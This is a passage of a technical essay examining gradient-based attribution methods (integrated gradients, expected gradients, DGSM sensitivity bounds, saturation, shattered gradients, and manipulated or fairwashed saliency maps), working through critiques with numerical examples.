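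Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for any attribution method that meets three requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline, an input that never affects the output must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of their scores. Any such method gives the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all these methods agree. For other smooth models, the largest second derivatives of f limit the size of the remainder, provided that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the scores.

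The scores of Chattopadhyay and colleagues need not add up in this way, so the theorem does not cover the ACE. The same second derivatives still produce both errors in the example. The second derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 2, so the curvature error is −½ × 2 × 2² = −4. The mixed derivative, taken once with respect to each input, is 1, so the interaction error is 1 × (5 − 2) × 2 = 6.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks. But less smoothing makes the second derivatives at the kinks larger, so the bound on the remainder becomes very loose for these networks.

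### A guarantee for the whole range

At a dose of 0 mg, the drug network has a gradient of zero for every patient, yet 3 mg lowers blood pressure by 18 mmHg on average. A zero gradient at one point is compatible with an effect of any size further away. Small gradients over the whole range are much more informative, because the output has to pass through all the values in between. If x ranges over an interval of width w, and m has no jumps, then the integral formula implies that

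|m(b) − m(a)| ≤ w × (mean of |∂f/∂x|)

for any a and b in the interval. The mean runs over all values of x in the interval and over the usual distribution of the other inputs. For doses from 0 to 3 mg, the mean absolute gradient is 6 mmHg per mg, so no change of dose can have an average effect above 18 mmHg. Going from 0 to 3 mg reaches this limit exactly.

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output, more often use squared gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the connection to variance: if someone adds tiny random noise to x, the variance of the output is roughly the squared gradient times the variance of the noise. The mean squared gradient over the whole input space,

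ν = E[(∂f/∂x)²],

is the main derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM). Scientists have applied such measures to environmental models, biology and geophysics.

The squared gradient limits an input's total share of the output variance, also known as its total Sobol' index. To define this share, assume that the inputs are independent. Hold the other inputs fixed, let x vary, and take the variance of the output. Average this over the other inputs and divide by the overall variance of f. The result, S, includes everything x does through interactions. Roustant and colleagues give a short derivation of the limit

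S ≤ C·ν / Var(f).

It uses a Poincaré inequality, which states that a function of one variable cannot vary much if its slope is small on average. A rough version for a function u of x, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, takes only a few steps:

1. For any two values x and y, the squared difference (u(x) − u(y))² is at most |x − y| times the mean of u′², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
2. The mean of |x − y| for two random values is 1/3.
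3. The variance of u is half of the mean squared difference, so it is at most 1/6 of the mean of u′².

A more careful argument lowers the constant from 1/6 to 1/π², or about 0.10. The limit on S comes from applying the inequality to f with the other inputs fixed, averaging over those inputs, and dividing by Var(f). The constant C depends only on the distribution of x, and for a normal distribution it equals the variance of x.

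*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) adds a lower limit for normal inputs, which uses the square of the mean gradient instead of the mean of the squared gradient. To try both on f = x₁² + x₁·x₂, suppose the inputs are independent and normal, with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. The variance of f is then 7.

| Input | Mean gradient | Mean squared gradient | Lower limit | True share S | Upper limit |
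|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 9 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.29 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The shares add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The upper limit for x₂ is exact because f is linear in x₂. The upper limit for x₁ is useless because shares can never exceed 1 anyway. Squaring the gradients matters for x₂ because its positive and negative gradients cancel in the mean.

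Large gradients are generally less informative than small ones. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), Kucherenko and Iooss warn that when a model is highly non-linear, ranking inputs by ν can give a very different order from ranking them by S. Suppose f = x₁ + 0.05·sin(100π·x₂), with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sine term oscillates so quickly that x₂ has a mean squared gradient of 123, compared with 1 for x₁, although x₂ accounts for only 1.5% of the variance.

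The limit is therefore most useful for screening out unimportant inputs. Roustant and colleagues suggest dropping an input if the upper limit on its share is below, say, 5%. Screening this way saves a lot of computation for models with many inputs. According to Kucherenko and Song, estimating the shares directly takes d + 1 runs per sampled point for d inputs. That is 785 runs for an image of 784 pixels, while computing the gradients takes one backward pass.

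Weighting the gradients can make the limit tighter. For a model that is linear in x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant 1/π² gives a limit 22% above the true share. Kucherenko and Song get the exact share for this model by weighting each squared gradient by x(1 − x)/2, which gives more weight to the middle of the range. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises this to other weights and distributions.

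Small gradients don't guarantee a small effect if the model can jump or if the data leave a gap. The threshold function has ν = 0, although its output varies. Roustant and colleagues illustrate the gap with an input that takes values only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and a smooth function that equals 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one. The gradient is zero at every data point because all the change happens in the gap. The same could happen with a drug that doctors give only in low or high doses. Ruling it out requires computing gradients at doses that no patient received.

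A finite sample can also miss a steep stretch, but the output values may reveal it. If the sampled outputs vary more than the sampled gradients can explain, some large gradients are missing. Onoda and colleagues used this idea to build a test for simulators. It compares the variance of the sampled gradients with the gradient variance of a roughly quadratic function whose outputs are equally spread out, and rejects the sampled gradients if their variance is much lower. On standard robot control tasks, however, they got strong results without the test by giving noisy gradients less weight, and they concluded that missed jumps had little effect on those tasks.

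## How do the other inputs bias the gradient at a single point?

At a dose of 1 mg in the drug network, the gradient is 2 for one patient and 6 for another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this dependence on the other inputs a bias. They say integrated gradients (IG), a method that averages many gradients, has the same bias because it does not average over the other inputs. Their evidence is two small examples with products and another group's experiment with shifted images.

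The drug has a larger effect on the second patient's predicted outcome, so a score that differs between the two patients could be correct. Whether the difference counts as bias depends on what each method is supposed to measure.

### The causal question behind each method

The plain gradient describes a tiny change in one case, so it says nothing about how far the input is from some reference value.

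Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way. Occlusion measures this drop exactly by replacing xᵢ with zero and running the network again. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the drop also equals xᵢ times the average gradient as xᵢ moves from zero to its actual value with the other inputs held fixed.

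In IG, all the inputs move together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, average the gradients along the line, and multiply by the distance in the studied input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

In practice, 20 to 300 points on the line are usually enough. The scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

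*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* interprets IG causally. Each gradient on the line between the baseline and the real case is the individual effect, per unit, of a tiny change in input i for an imaginary case at that point. IG averages these effects and multiplies the average by the total change in input i.

The result depends on the baseline, which can be hard to choose. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average IG over baselines drawn at random from the data. They call the result expected gradients:

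EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))],

where x′ is a random record and α is a random number between 0 and 1. These scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the mean output.

Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local method and the methods that multiply by a distance global ones. Even the global methods explain only one case at a time. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of IG on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, lists the lack of any direct global understanding of the network as a limitation.

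### One input value, two scores

Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the bias of IG with f(a, b) = ab and the baseline (2, 2). They compare two cases in which a is 3:

| Case | Output | IG score of a | IG score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| (3, 100) | 300 | 51 | 245 | 296 |

The paper calls the result misleading because the score of the input a rises from 3.5 to 51, even though its value and baseline are the same in both cases. The paper prints slightly lower numbers, such as 50.951 instead of 51, which match a sum over 1,000 points rather than the exact integral.

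However, the effect of a does depend on b. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output if b is 5, and 100 if b is 100. On the way from (2, 2) to (3, 100), b takes every value from 2 to 100. Since the gradient with respect to a always equals b, 51 is the effect of raising a from 2 to 3, averaged over values of b between 2 and 100. Likewise, 3.5 is the average effect over values of b between 2 and 5.

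Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that the entire change in the output is due to b. That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but both IG calculations start from (2, 2), where a is lower. If we use (3, 5) as the baseline for (3, 100), IG gives a score of 0 to a and 95 × 3 = 285 to b, which matches their argument.

The score for a is lower than its effect in the actual case (51 rather than 100) because a interacts with b. Changing a back to 2 in the case (3, 100) lowers the output by 100, and changing only b back to 2 lowers it by 294. Changing both lowers it by 296, which is 98 less than the sum of the separate effects. That sum counts the interaction of 98 twice, so scores that add up to 296 must count it only once. According to *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), IG gives each input half of a pairwise interaction. Here this means subtracting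 49 from each effect, which leaves 51 for a and 245 for b.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, require an attribution method to divide an interaction only among the inputs that take part in it. IG meets this requirement in the example, but other divisions would too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

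Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would add up to the effect of removing that group. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study can achieve this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. In one of their tests, they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Removing the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the output most at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those chosen by IG had changed it more. Occlusion measures what one pixel does while all the others are present, so it can miss pixels that matter only as a group.

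We can read 51 as an average effect over b because the gradient with respect to a does not depend on a itself. The same reading can fail when the gradient does depend on its own input, as in the drug network, f = z·x². Suppose the baseline is 0 mg with z = 1, and a patient with z = 3 takes 3 mg. The effect of going from 0 to 3 mg, averaged over values of z between 1 and 3, is 18 mmHg. IG gives the dose a score of 21, because the line from the baseline to the patient combines the highest doses, where the curve is steepest, with the highest values of z. In general, IG mixes many small effects in different imaginary cases, and it need not equal the average effect of any one change.

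### Bias or variation between cases?

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average, not merely if it varies. To apply this definition to f = ab, suppose a and b are independent in the population, with means of 2 and 20. Then m(a) = 20a, and the ACE of a = 3 compared with a = 2 is 20.

| Score of a | Case (3, 5) | Case (3, 100) | Mean over all cases with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
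| Gradient × change from 2 to 3 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Individual effect of 3 instead of 2 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| IG with baseline (2, 2) | 3.5 | 51 | 11 |
| Expected gradients | 12.5 | 60 | 20 |
| ACE | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The gradient is 15 below the ACE in one case and 80 above it in the other, because the individual effect varies between cases. The critics are right that the gradient from a single case can be a badly wrong estimate of the average effect. But the errors cancel across the population, so the gradient is unbiased in this example.

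IG is biased here. Its mean score is 11 instead of 20 because the baseline sets b to 2, far below its mean. With a baseline of (2, 20), the mean score would also be 20. The criticism of bias therefore applies more to IG than to the plain gradient.

Expected gradients remove the bias in this example by using the whole population as baselines, but they don't always succeed. Suppose f = x·z², where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of x. Since z² is always 1, raising x by 1 always raises the output by 1. But in half of the random baselines, z has the opposite sign from the case we want to explain, so the line between them passes through values of z that never occur in the data. The effect of x at each point is z², which averages only 1/3 along this line. In the other half of the baselines, z² stays at 1, so expected gradients give x only (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 of its true effect.

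The ACE has the opposite weakness when it is used to explain a single case, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues also propose. It gives the input a the same score of 20 in both cases, although the individual effects are 5 and 100. A doctor choosing one patient's dose needs the individual effect, while a regulator comparing drugs may prefer the average.

### Which input contributed more?

The critics' other example is the product x₁x₂ at (5, 1000), where the gradient is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Chattopadhyay and colleagues maintain that x₂ nevertheless contributes more to the output of 5000. They accept that gradients show how much a small change in an input would affect the output, but argue that gradients cannot show which input was responsible for the output.

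Responsibility requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not state a baseline for this example, and the answer depends on it:

| Baseline | IG score of x₁ | IG score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2500 | 2500 |
| (1, 1) | 2002 | 2997 |
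| (1, 900) | 3800 | 300 |

With a baseline of zero, IG gives the two inputs equal scores. Gradient times input also scores them equally, at 5000 each, which makes sense because the product becomes zero if either input does. For a general baseline (c₁, c₂), the IG score of x₂ exceeds that of x₁ by 1000c₁ − 5c₂. If both baselines are positive, x₂ therefore scores higher only if it has risen from its baseline by a larger factor than x₁ has.

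This condition is still necessary with the ACE. If the inputs are independent and we measure each effect from the input's mean, the same formula determines the ranking, with the means in place of c₁ and c₂. For example, if x₁ has a mean of 1 and x₂ a mean of 900, the ACE of x₁ = 5 is 4 × 900 = 3600 and the ACE of x₂ = 1000 is 100 × 1 = 100, so the critics' measure ranks the inputs in the same order as the gradient.

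Chattopadhyay and colleagues also judge the two product examples by different standards. In the first, they say that a and b clearly have equal causal strength, which is true of the function, since swapping a and b leaves the product unchanged. In the second, they say that x₂ matters more, but the function is the same, so this can only be a claim about the particular case.

Gradients can rank two inputs in the reverse order of their contributions even when the inputs don't interact. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which two investments produce a total capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Neither gradient depends on the other input, so bias from other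 inputs cannot explain the reversal. The rankings differ because a gradient measures the return per dollar, while a contribution also depends on the amount invested.

### The shifted images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also base their charge on experiments in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. For the shifted images, they copied the first network without retraining it and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every image, with 98.3% accuracy, so one would expect the explanations to be the same too.

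They also tried shifts that differ between pixels, such as adding a checkered pattern to every image and again cancelling it in the first layer.

| Method | After subtracting 1 everywhere | After adding a checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
| IG, all-zero baseline | changed | changed |
| IG, baseline of the lowest pixel value | unchanged | changed |

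They also computed a shift that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the explanations produced by gradient times input and by IG with either baseline, although it had no influence on the prediction.

The formula for IG explains these results. It contains the difference x − x′, so every score would stay the same if the baseline x′ shifted with the data. An all-zero baseline does not shift. It is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second, so the two sets of scores compare the input with different images. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value does shift with the data when every pixel changes by the same amount. But this baseline is a uniform image, so it cannot match a shift that varies between pixels, such as an added checkered pattern or picture of a cat.

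The experiments do not establish Chattopadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that the values of the other inputs bias each input's score, because a score can change with a shift even when there are no other inputs. Suppose a model's only input is a temperature in degrees Celsius, and it predicts twice that temperature. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives 2 × 20 = 40. If the same model takes its input in kelvins and subtracts 273 first, gradient times input gives 2 × 293 = 586. Conversely, the plain gradient does not change under any such shift, yet for f = ab the gradient with respect to a is b.

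The experiments do establish that a baseline needs a meaning in terms of the data. Erion and colleagues add that with a black baseline, black pixels can never receive a score, because their distance from the baseline is zero. Expected gradients pass the shift tests because their baselines come from the data and shift when the data shift. The ACE of Chattopadhyay and colleagues passes for the same reason, since its default baseline is an average over the range of the input.

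### Gradients as faithful explanations

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the plain gradient for models that are differentiable and have continuous inputs. They call a list of scores s, one per input, locally faithful in quantity if it predicts the effect of small changes h:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·s + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself. They prove that the gradient is the only attribution method that meets this requirement. The proof is short because the requirement is essentially the definition of a derivative.

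The theorem is still useful because it makes the reply to the charge of bias precise. For f = ab, the only faithful score of a is b. A method that assigns the same score to a at (3, 5) and (3, 100) must be wrong about small changes in at least one case. But Potyka and colleagues acknowledge other ways to define faithfulness in quantity, and someone who wants a population average has no reason to accept this one.

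They also define a weaker requirement, that the sign of a score should match the direction of the effect. A non-zero gradient has the right sign for small changes, and for changes of any size if the model's output only ever rises or only ever falls as the input increases. For other models, there may be no single correct sign. In one of their examples, the predicted probability of an anomaly is 0.56 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1. Raising x from −0.5 first lowers the probability and then raises it, so neither a positive nor a negative score would be right for all changes.

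The experiments used data on forged banknotes, breast cancer and diabetes. The first models trained were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability. A rank correlation then measured how closely the ranking of the scores matched the ranking of the weights, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Diabetes | Banknotes | Breast cancer |
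|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SILO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.27 |

LIME and SILO fit a simple linear model around the case. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs.

The gradient could not have failed this test, as Potyka and colleagues themselves point out. In a logistic regression, each input's gradient is its weight times a factor that is the same for all inputs. For the first diabetes patient in the test set, the weight for glucose is 4.92 and the gradient is 0.934, so the factor is 0.19. This factor depends on all of the patient's inputs. It is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and close to zero when the probability is near 0% or 100%. The other inputs therefore change the size of every gradient but not the order in which the gradients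 rank the inputs.

Potyka and colleagues describe the SHAP scores as looking quite random, but a simpler explanation is that the scores depend on how far each input is from its mean. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. An input with a large positive weight therefore gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. The same reasoning applies roughly to the probability from a logistic regression, which is not quite linear. SHAP would correlate poorly with the weights even if it were computed perfectly, because it measures how much the input's actual value raised or lowered a particular prediction.

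When neural networks replaced the logistic regressions, the gradient's scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with LIME's, 0.29 to 0.87 with SILO's and 0.26 to 0.30 with SHAP's. The correct scores were unknown, so these correlations show only how similar the methods are. Potyka and colleagues prefer the gradient because it has a clear meaning and no sampling noise, but they call it a philosophical question whether scores should represent what the gradient measures. The gradient was also much faster, taking 0.24 milliseconds per explanation on the diabetes network, compared with 603 for SHAP.

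A test of larger changes can produce nearly the opposite result. Erion and colleagues compared methods on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, keeping or removing inputs according to their scores and measuring the effect. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of the 18, usually by a small margin. In one benchmark, which keeps the inputs with positive scores and replaces the rest with their means, expected gradients reached 3.73 and IG 3.67. Plain gradients reached only 0.10, compared with 0.03 for random scores. A positive gradient means that raising the input would raise the output, but the input's current value may be below average and already be lowering the output. When the same benchmark used only the size of the scores, plain gradients reached 0.84, compared with 0.91 for expected gradients and 0.59 for random scores.

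## Why can a gradient miss a large effect or change erratically?

Besides bias, Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticize gradients for a problem they call sensitivity. They mean that in flat regions of a network, a gradient can be close to zero even though a larger change to the input would alter the output a lot. The name is confusing because researchers also use it for nearly the opposite problem, where gradients change sharply when someone alters the input slightly or retrains the network.

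### Flat regions

The requirement that gradients violate there is the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. Suppose that a case and its baseline differ in only one input, and that the outputs differ too. The axiom then requires a non-zero score for that input. Their counterexample to the gradient is a network with a single ReLU neuron:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1. But the output already reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

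Smooth functions have nearly the same problem. For f = 1 − exp(−5x), raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993. The gradient is 5 at x = 0, about five times that increase, and 0.034 at x = 1, about one thirtieth of it. This is an extreme case of the curvature error.

Averaging the gradient over other inputs helps only if the output levels off at different points in different cases. Take f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − z), where z has a standard normal distribution. At x = 2, the output is still rising in 16% of cases, so the average slope is 0.16. Multiplying this slope by the change of 2 estimates an effect of 0.32, but the actual average effect of going from 0 to 2 is 1.

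The ACE can violate the axiom in individual cases, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that it satisfies the axiom because it includes a baseline. If f = x·z, and z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, raising x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 or −1 in every case, but these changes average to an ACE of zero.

Flat regions, or saturation, are common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They raised the brightness of 30 random photographs from black to normal and recorded the score of the predicted class. The score levelled off for all 30, and for most of them by 20% of normal brightness. The scores before the network's last step and the activity of the hidden layers also levelled off, so the saturation did not come only from that last step, which converts scores to probabilities and is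 bound to flatten near 100%.

One photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues tested shows a camera, which the network recognised with 99.38% confidence. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the confidence to 99.66%, so the prediction did not depend on them. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important features vanish only once the network has learned those features well. If so, better training will not remove the problem.

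Newer models also saturate. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) averaged over 100 photographs and found that the output stays flat near the black image, changes rapidly, then levels off. Language models show hints of something similar. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods for finding the internal components that matter for a task, with higher scores being better. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient times input scored 0.14, while IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On four grammar tasks, the two methods scored almost the same. Either saturation or another kind of curvature would explain the gap in arithmetic.

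### Different gradients for similar inputs

A nearly straight function can have a gradient that changes sharply over short distances. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11 and goes from one extreme to the other each time x increases by about 0.003.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that a deep network's gradient can change erratically before training. They built ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, set the weights at random, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with almost no correlation between the gradients at neighboring inputs.

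Their explanation uses the fact that the gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output, counting only paths on which every neuron is active:

1. They assume that a typical input activates half of the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter are active for both of two typical inputs.
2. Of the neurons that are active for one input, half are therefore active for the other.
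3. A path through L layers that is active for one input is active for the other with probability 1/2ᴸ.
4. Contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between them is 1/2ᴸ.

For 10 layers, this is about 0.001. Correlations fall much more slowly in residual networks, where connections let the signal skip layers. With batch normalisation, a standard form of rescaling, they fall roughly as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 for 100 layers, or 0.7 if what each layer adds is divided by ten.

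These results are for random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients to become less erratic during training, but trained networks can still have quite erratic gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

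Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels in 512 photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether the scores came from the gradient, IG or a related method called DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps of the scores stayed about the same, and most of the changes were local. This instability is therefore a bigger problem for using a gradient to judge a single pixel than for finding which part of the photograph matters.

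### Deliberate changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to the input that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. These changes disrupted the maps far more than random noise did. In one photograph of a truck, the changes moved the highest scores to a cloud above the truck. IG was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

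When the input moves by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient never changes. For a model of the form g(w·x), Ghorbani and colleagues calculate that the relative change in each score is (w·δ)·g″/g′. An attacker can shift every input slightly in the direction of its weight. These shifts add up in w·δ, so the possible change grows with the number of inputs.

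This simple model explains only part of the result. All of its scores change by the same factor, so the pattern of the map stays the same. The attacks on real networks also changed the pattern, which requires several neurons with different weights.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) could choose the new map in advance. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, another older image classifier, using 100 photographs for each method. For each photograph, they adjusted the pixels over a few thousand steps until its map resembled that of a different photograph. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another photograph a map showing the text "this explanation was manipulated". The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

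Recent attacks still work. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks three methods, including plain gradients and IG, using photographs from the class that the network ranks second. The network's confidence changed by less than 5% on average, except at the strongest settings. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) uses changes that people can't see to redirect the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while preserving its predictions.

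Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct both before and after such an attack. It measures the effect of a tiny change at each input, and the network does respond differently to tiny changes at the original and altered inputs. The attacks therefore show that the pointwise gradient can be a poor guide to anything beyond a tiny change, but they don't refute its causal reading. An average over 1,000 cases would be much harder to manipulate, since changing one case has little effect on it.

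### Models that agree on the data but not in their gradients

Gradients can also differ between networks that make the same predictions. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two copies of a 50-layer residual network, each on a different half-million photographs. They compared the networks' saliency maps for new photographs using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images.

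| Networks compared | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different training photographs | 0.163 | 0.270 |
| Residual network and Swin transformer | 0.095 | 0.172 |
| Residual network and ConvNeXt | 0.102 | 0.208 |
| Swin transformer and ConvNeXt | 0.201 | 0.268 |

Swin and ConvNeXt are more recent designs. The two copies of the same network shared only about 57 of their 500 highest-scoring pixels.

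The data partly explain this. Changing a photograph's pixels at random would almost never produce something that looks like another photograph, because real images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Training compares the network's outputs with the right answers on this surface, so it constrains how the output changes along the surface but not how it changes when the input leaves it. Nearly all directions leave the surface, and changing a single pixel usually does too.

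Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The model computes a score of 0.9·gender + 0.1·income and converts it to a probability, so it discriminates heavily against women. Now the bank adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 40% of income. The expression 0.4·income − tax is then zero for every applicant, and the bank can add it to the score 1,000 times without changing a single decision:

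| Input | Gradient of original score | Gradient of altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0 | −1000 |

An auditor who ranks the inputs by gradient would conclude that the altered model relies on money and hardly at all on gender. But the gradient for gender is still 0.9, so an auditor who looked at its absolute size would not make this mistake.

Replacing the gradient with an average effect does not solve this problem. The altered score is linear, so if we change the income and leave the tax alone, the average effect is also 400.1 per unit. That is true of the altered model, but no real applicant has such a combination of income and tax. If the tax changes along with the income, as it does in reality, the effect is 400.1 − 0.4 × 1000 = 0.1, the same as in the original model.

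Anders and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any classifier with bounded derivatives. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, then for any target map there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface and has a gradient map close to the target. With suitably scaled scores, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D. Keeping the outputs on the surface the same fixes the gradient only along the surface's d directions, so it can be changed freely in the other D − d.

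They also retrained image classifiers so that every map would show the number 42. The similarity index between the maps and this target was about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One retrained network produced the false map for the gradient, gradient times input and IG.

One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. In the loan example, the original and altered models then both give 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. But the method requires knowing the surface, and estimating it for one set of small colour images took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected gradient also no longer describes the effect of changing one input while leaving the rest alone.

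### Averaging along a path

IG deals with flat regions by averaging gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The finite difference f(2) − f(0) also crosses the flat region.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) removed the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels from each of 150 photographs. GoogLeNet's score fell further when the pixels were ranked by IG than when they were ranked by the gradient. The researchers caution that photographs with missing pixels look unnatural, which may itself lower the score.

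The disadvantage is that the scores depend on the path. For f = x₁x₂, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a score of ½. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The sensitivity axiom allows both sets of scores because it applies only when a single input differs from its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

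IG depends on the baseline and measures only the net change in output from that baseline. For f = x(2 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2, so IG gives x = 2 a score of zero relative to a baseline of 0.

Evenly spaced points on the path are also often in flat regions. If the output has levelled off by 20% of normal brightness, 80% of the points contribute mostly noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* therefore divides the output change at each step among the inputs in proportion to exp(g²/τ), where g is an input's gradient and a larger τ makes the shares more equal. Across eleven image classifiers, the resulting maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method.

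But the scores are stable partly because they depend less on the gradients, and they don't estimate each input's effect. For example, if a model has two inputs and f = x₁, then x₂ has no effect. With τ = 3, the value used in most of the paper's tests, x₂ still gets a share of 42%, and x₁ gets 58%.

### Averaging under noise

Smilkov and colleagues proposed a method called SmoothGrad for erratic gradients. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results. With infinitely many samples, the score of input i is

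E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + z)],

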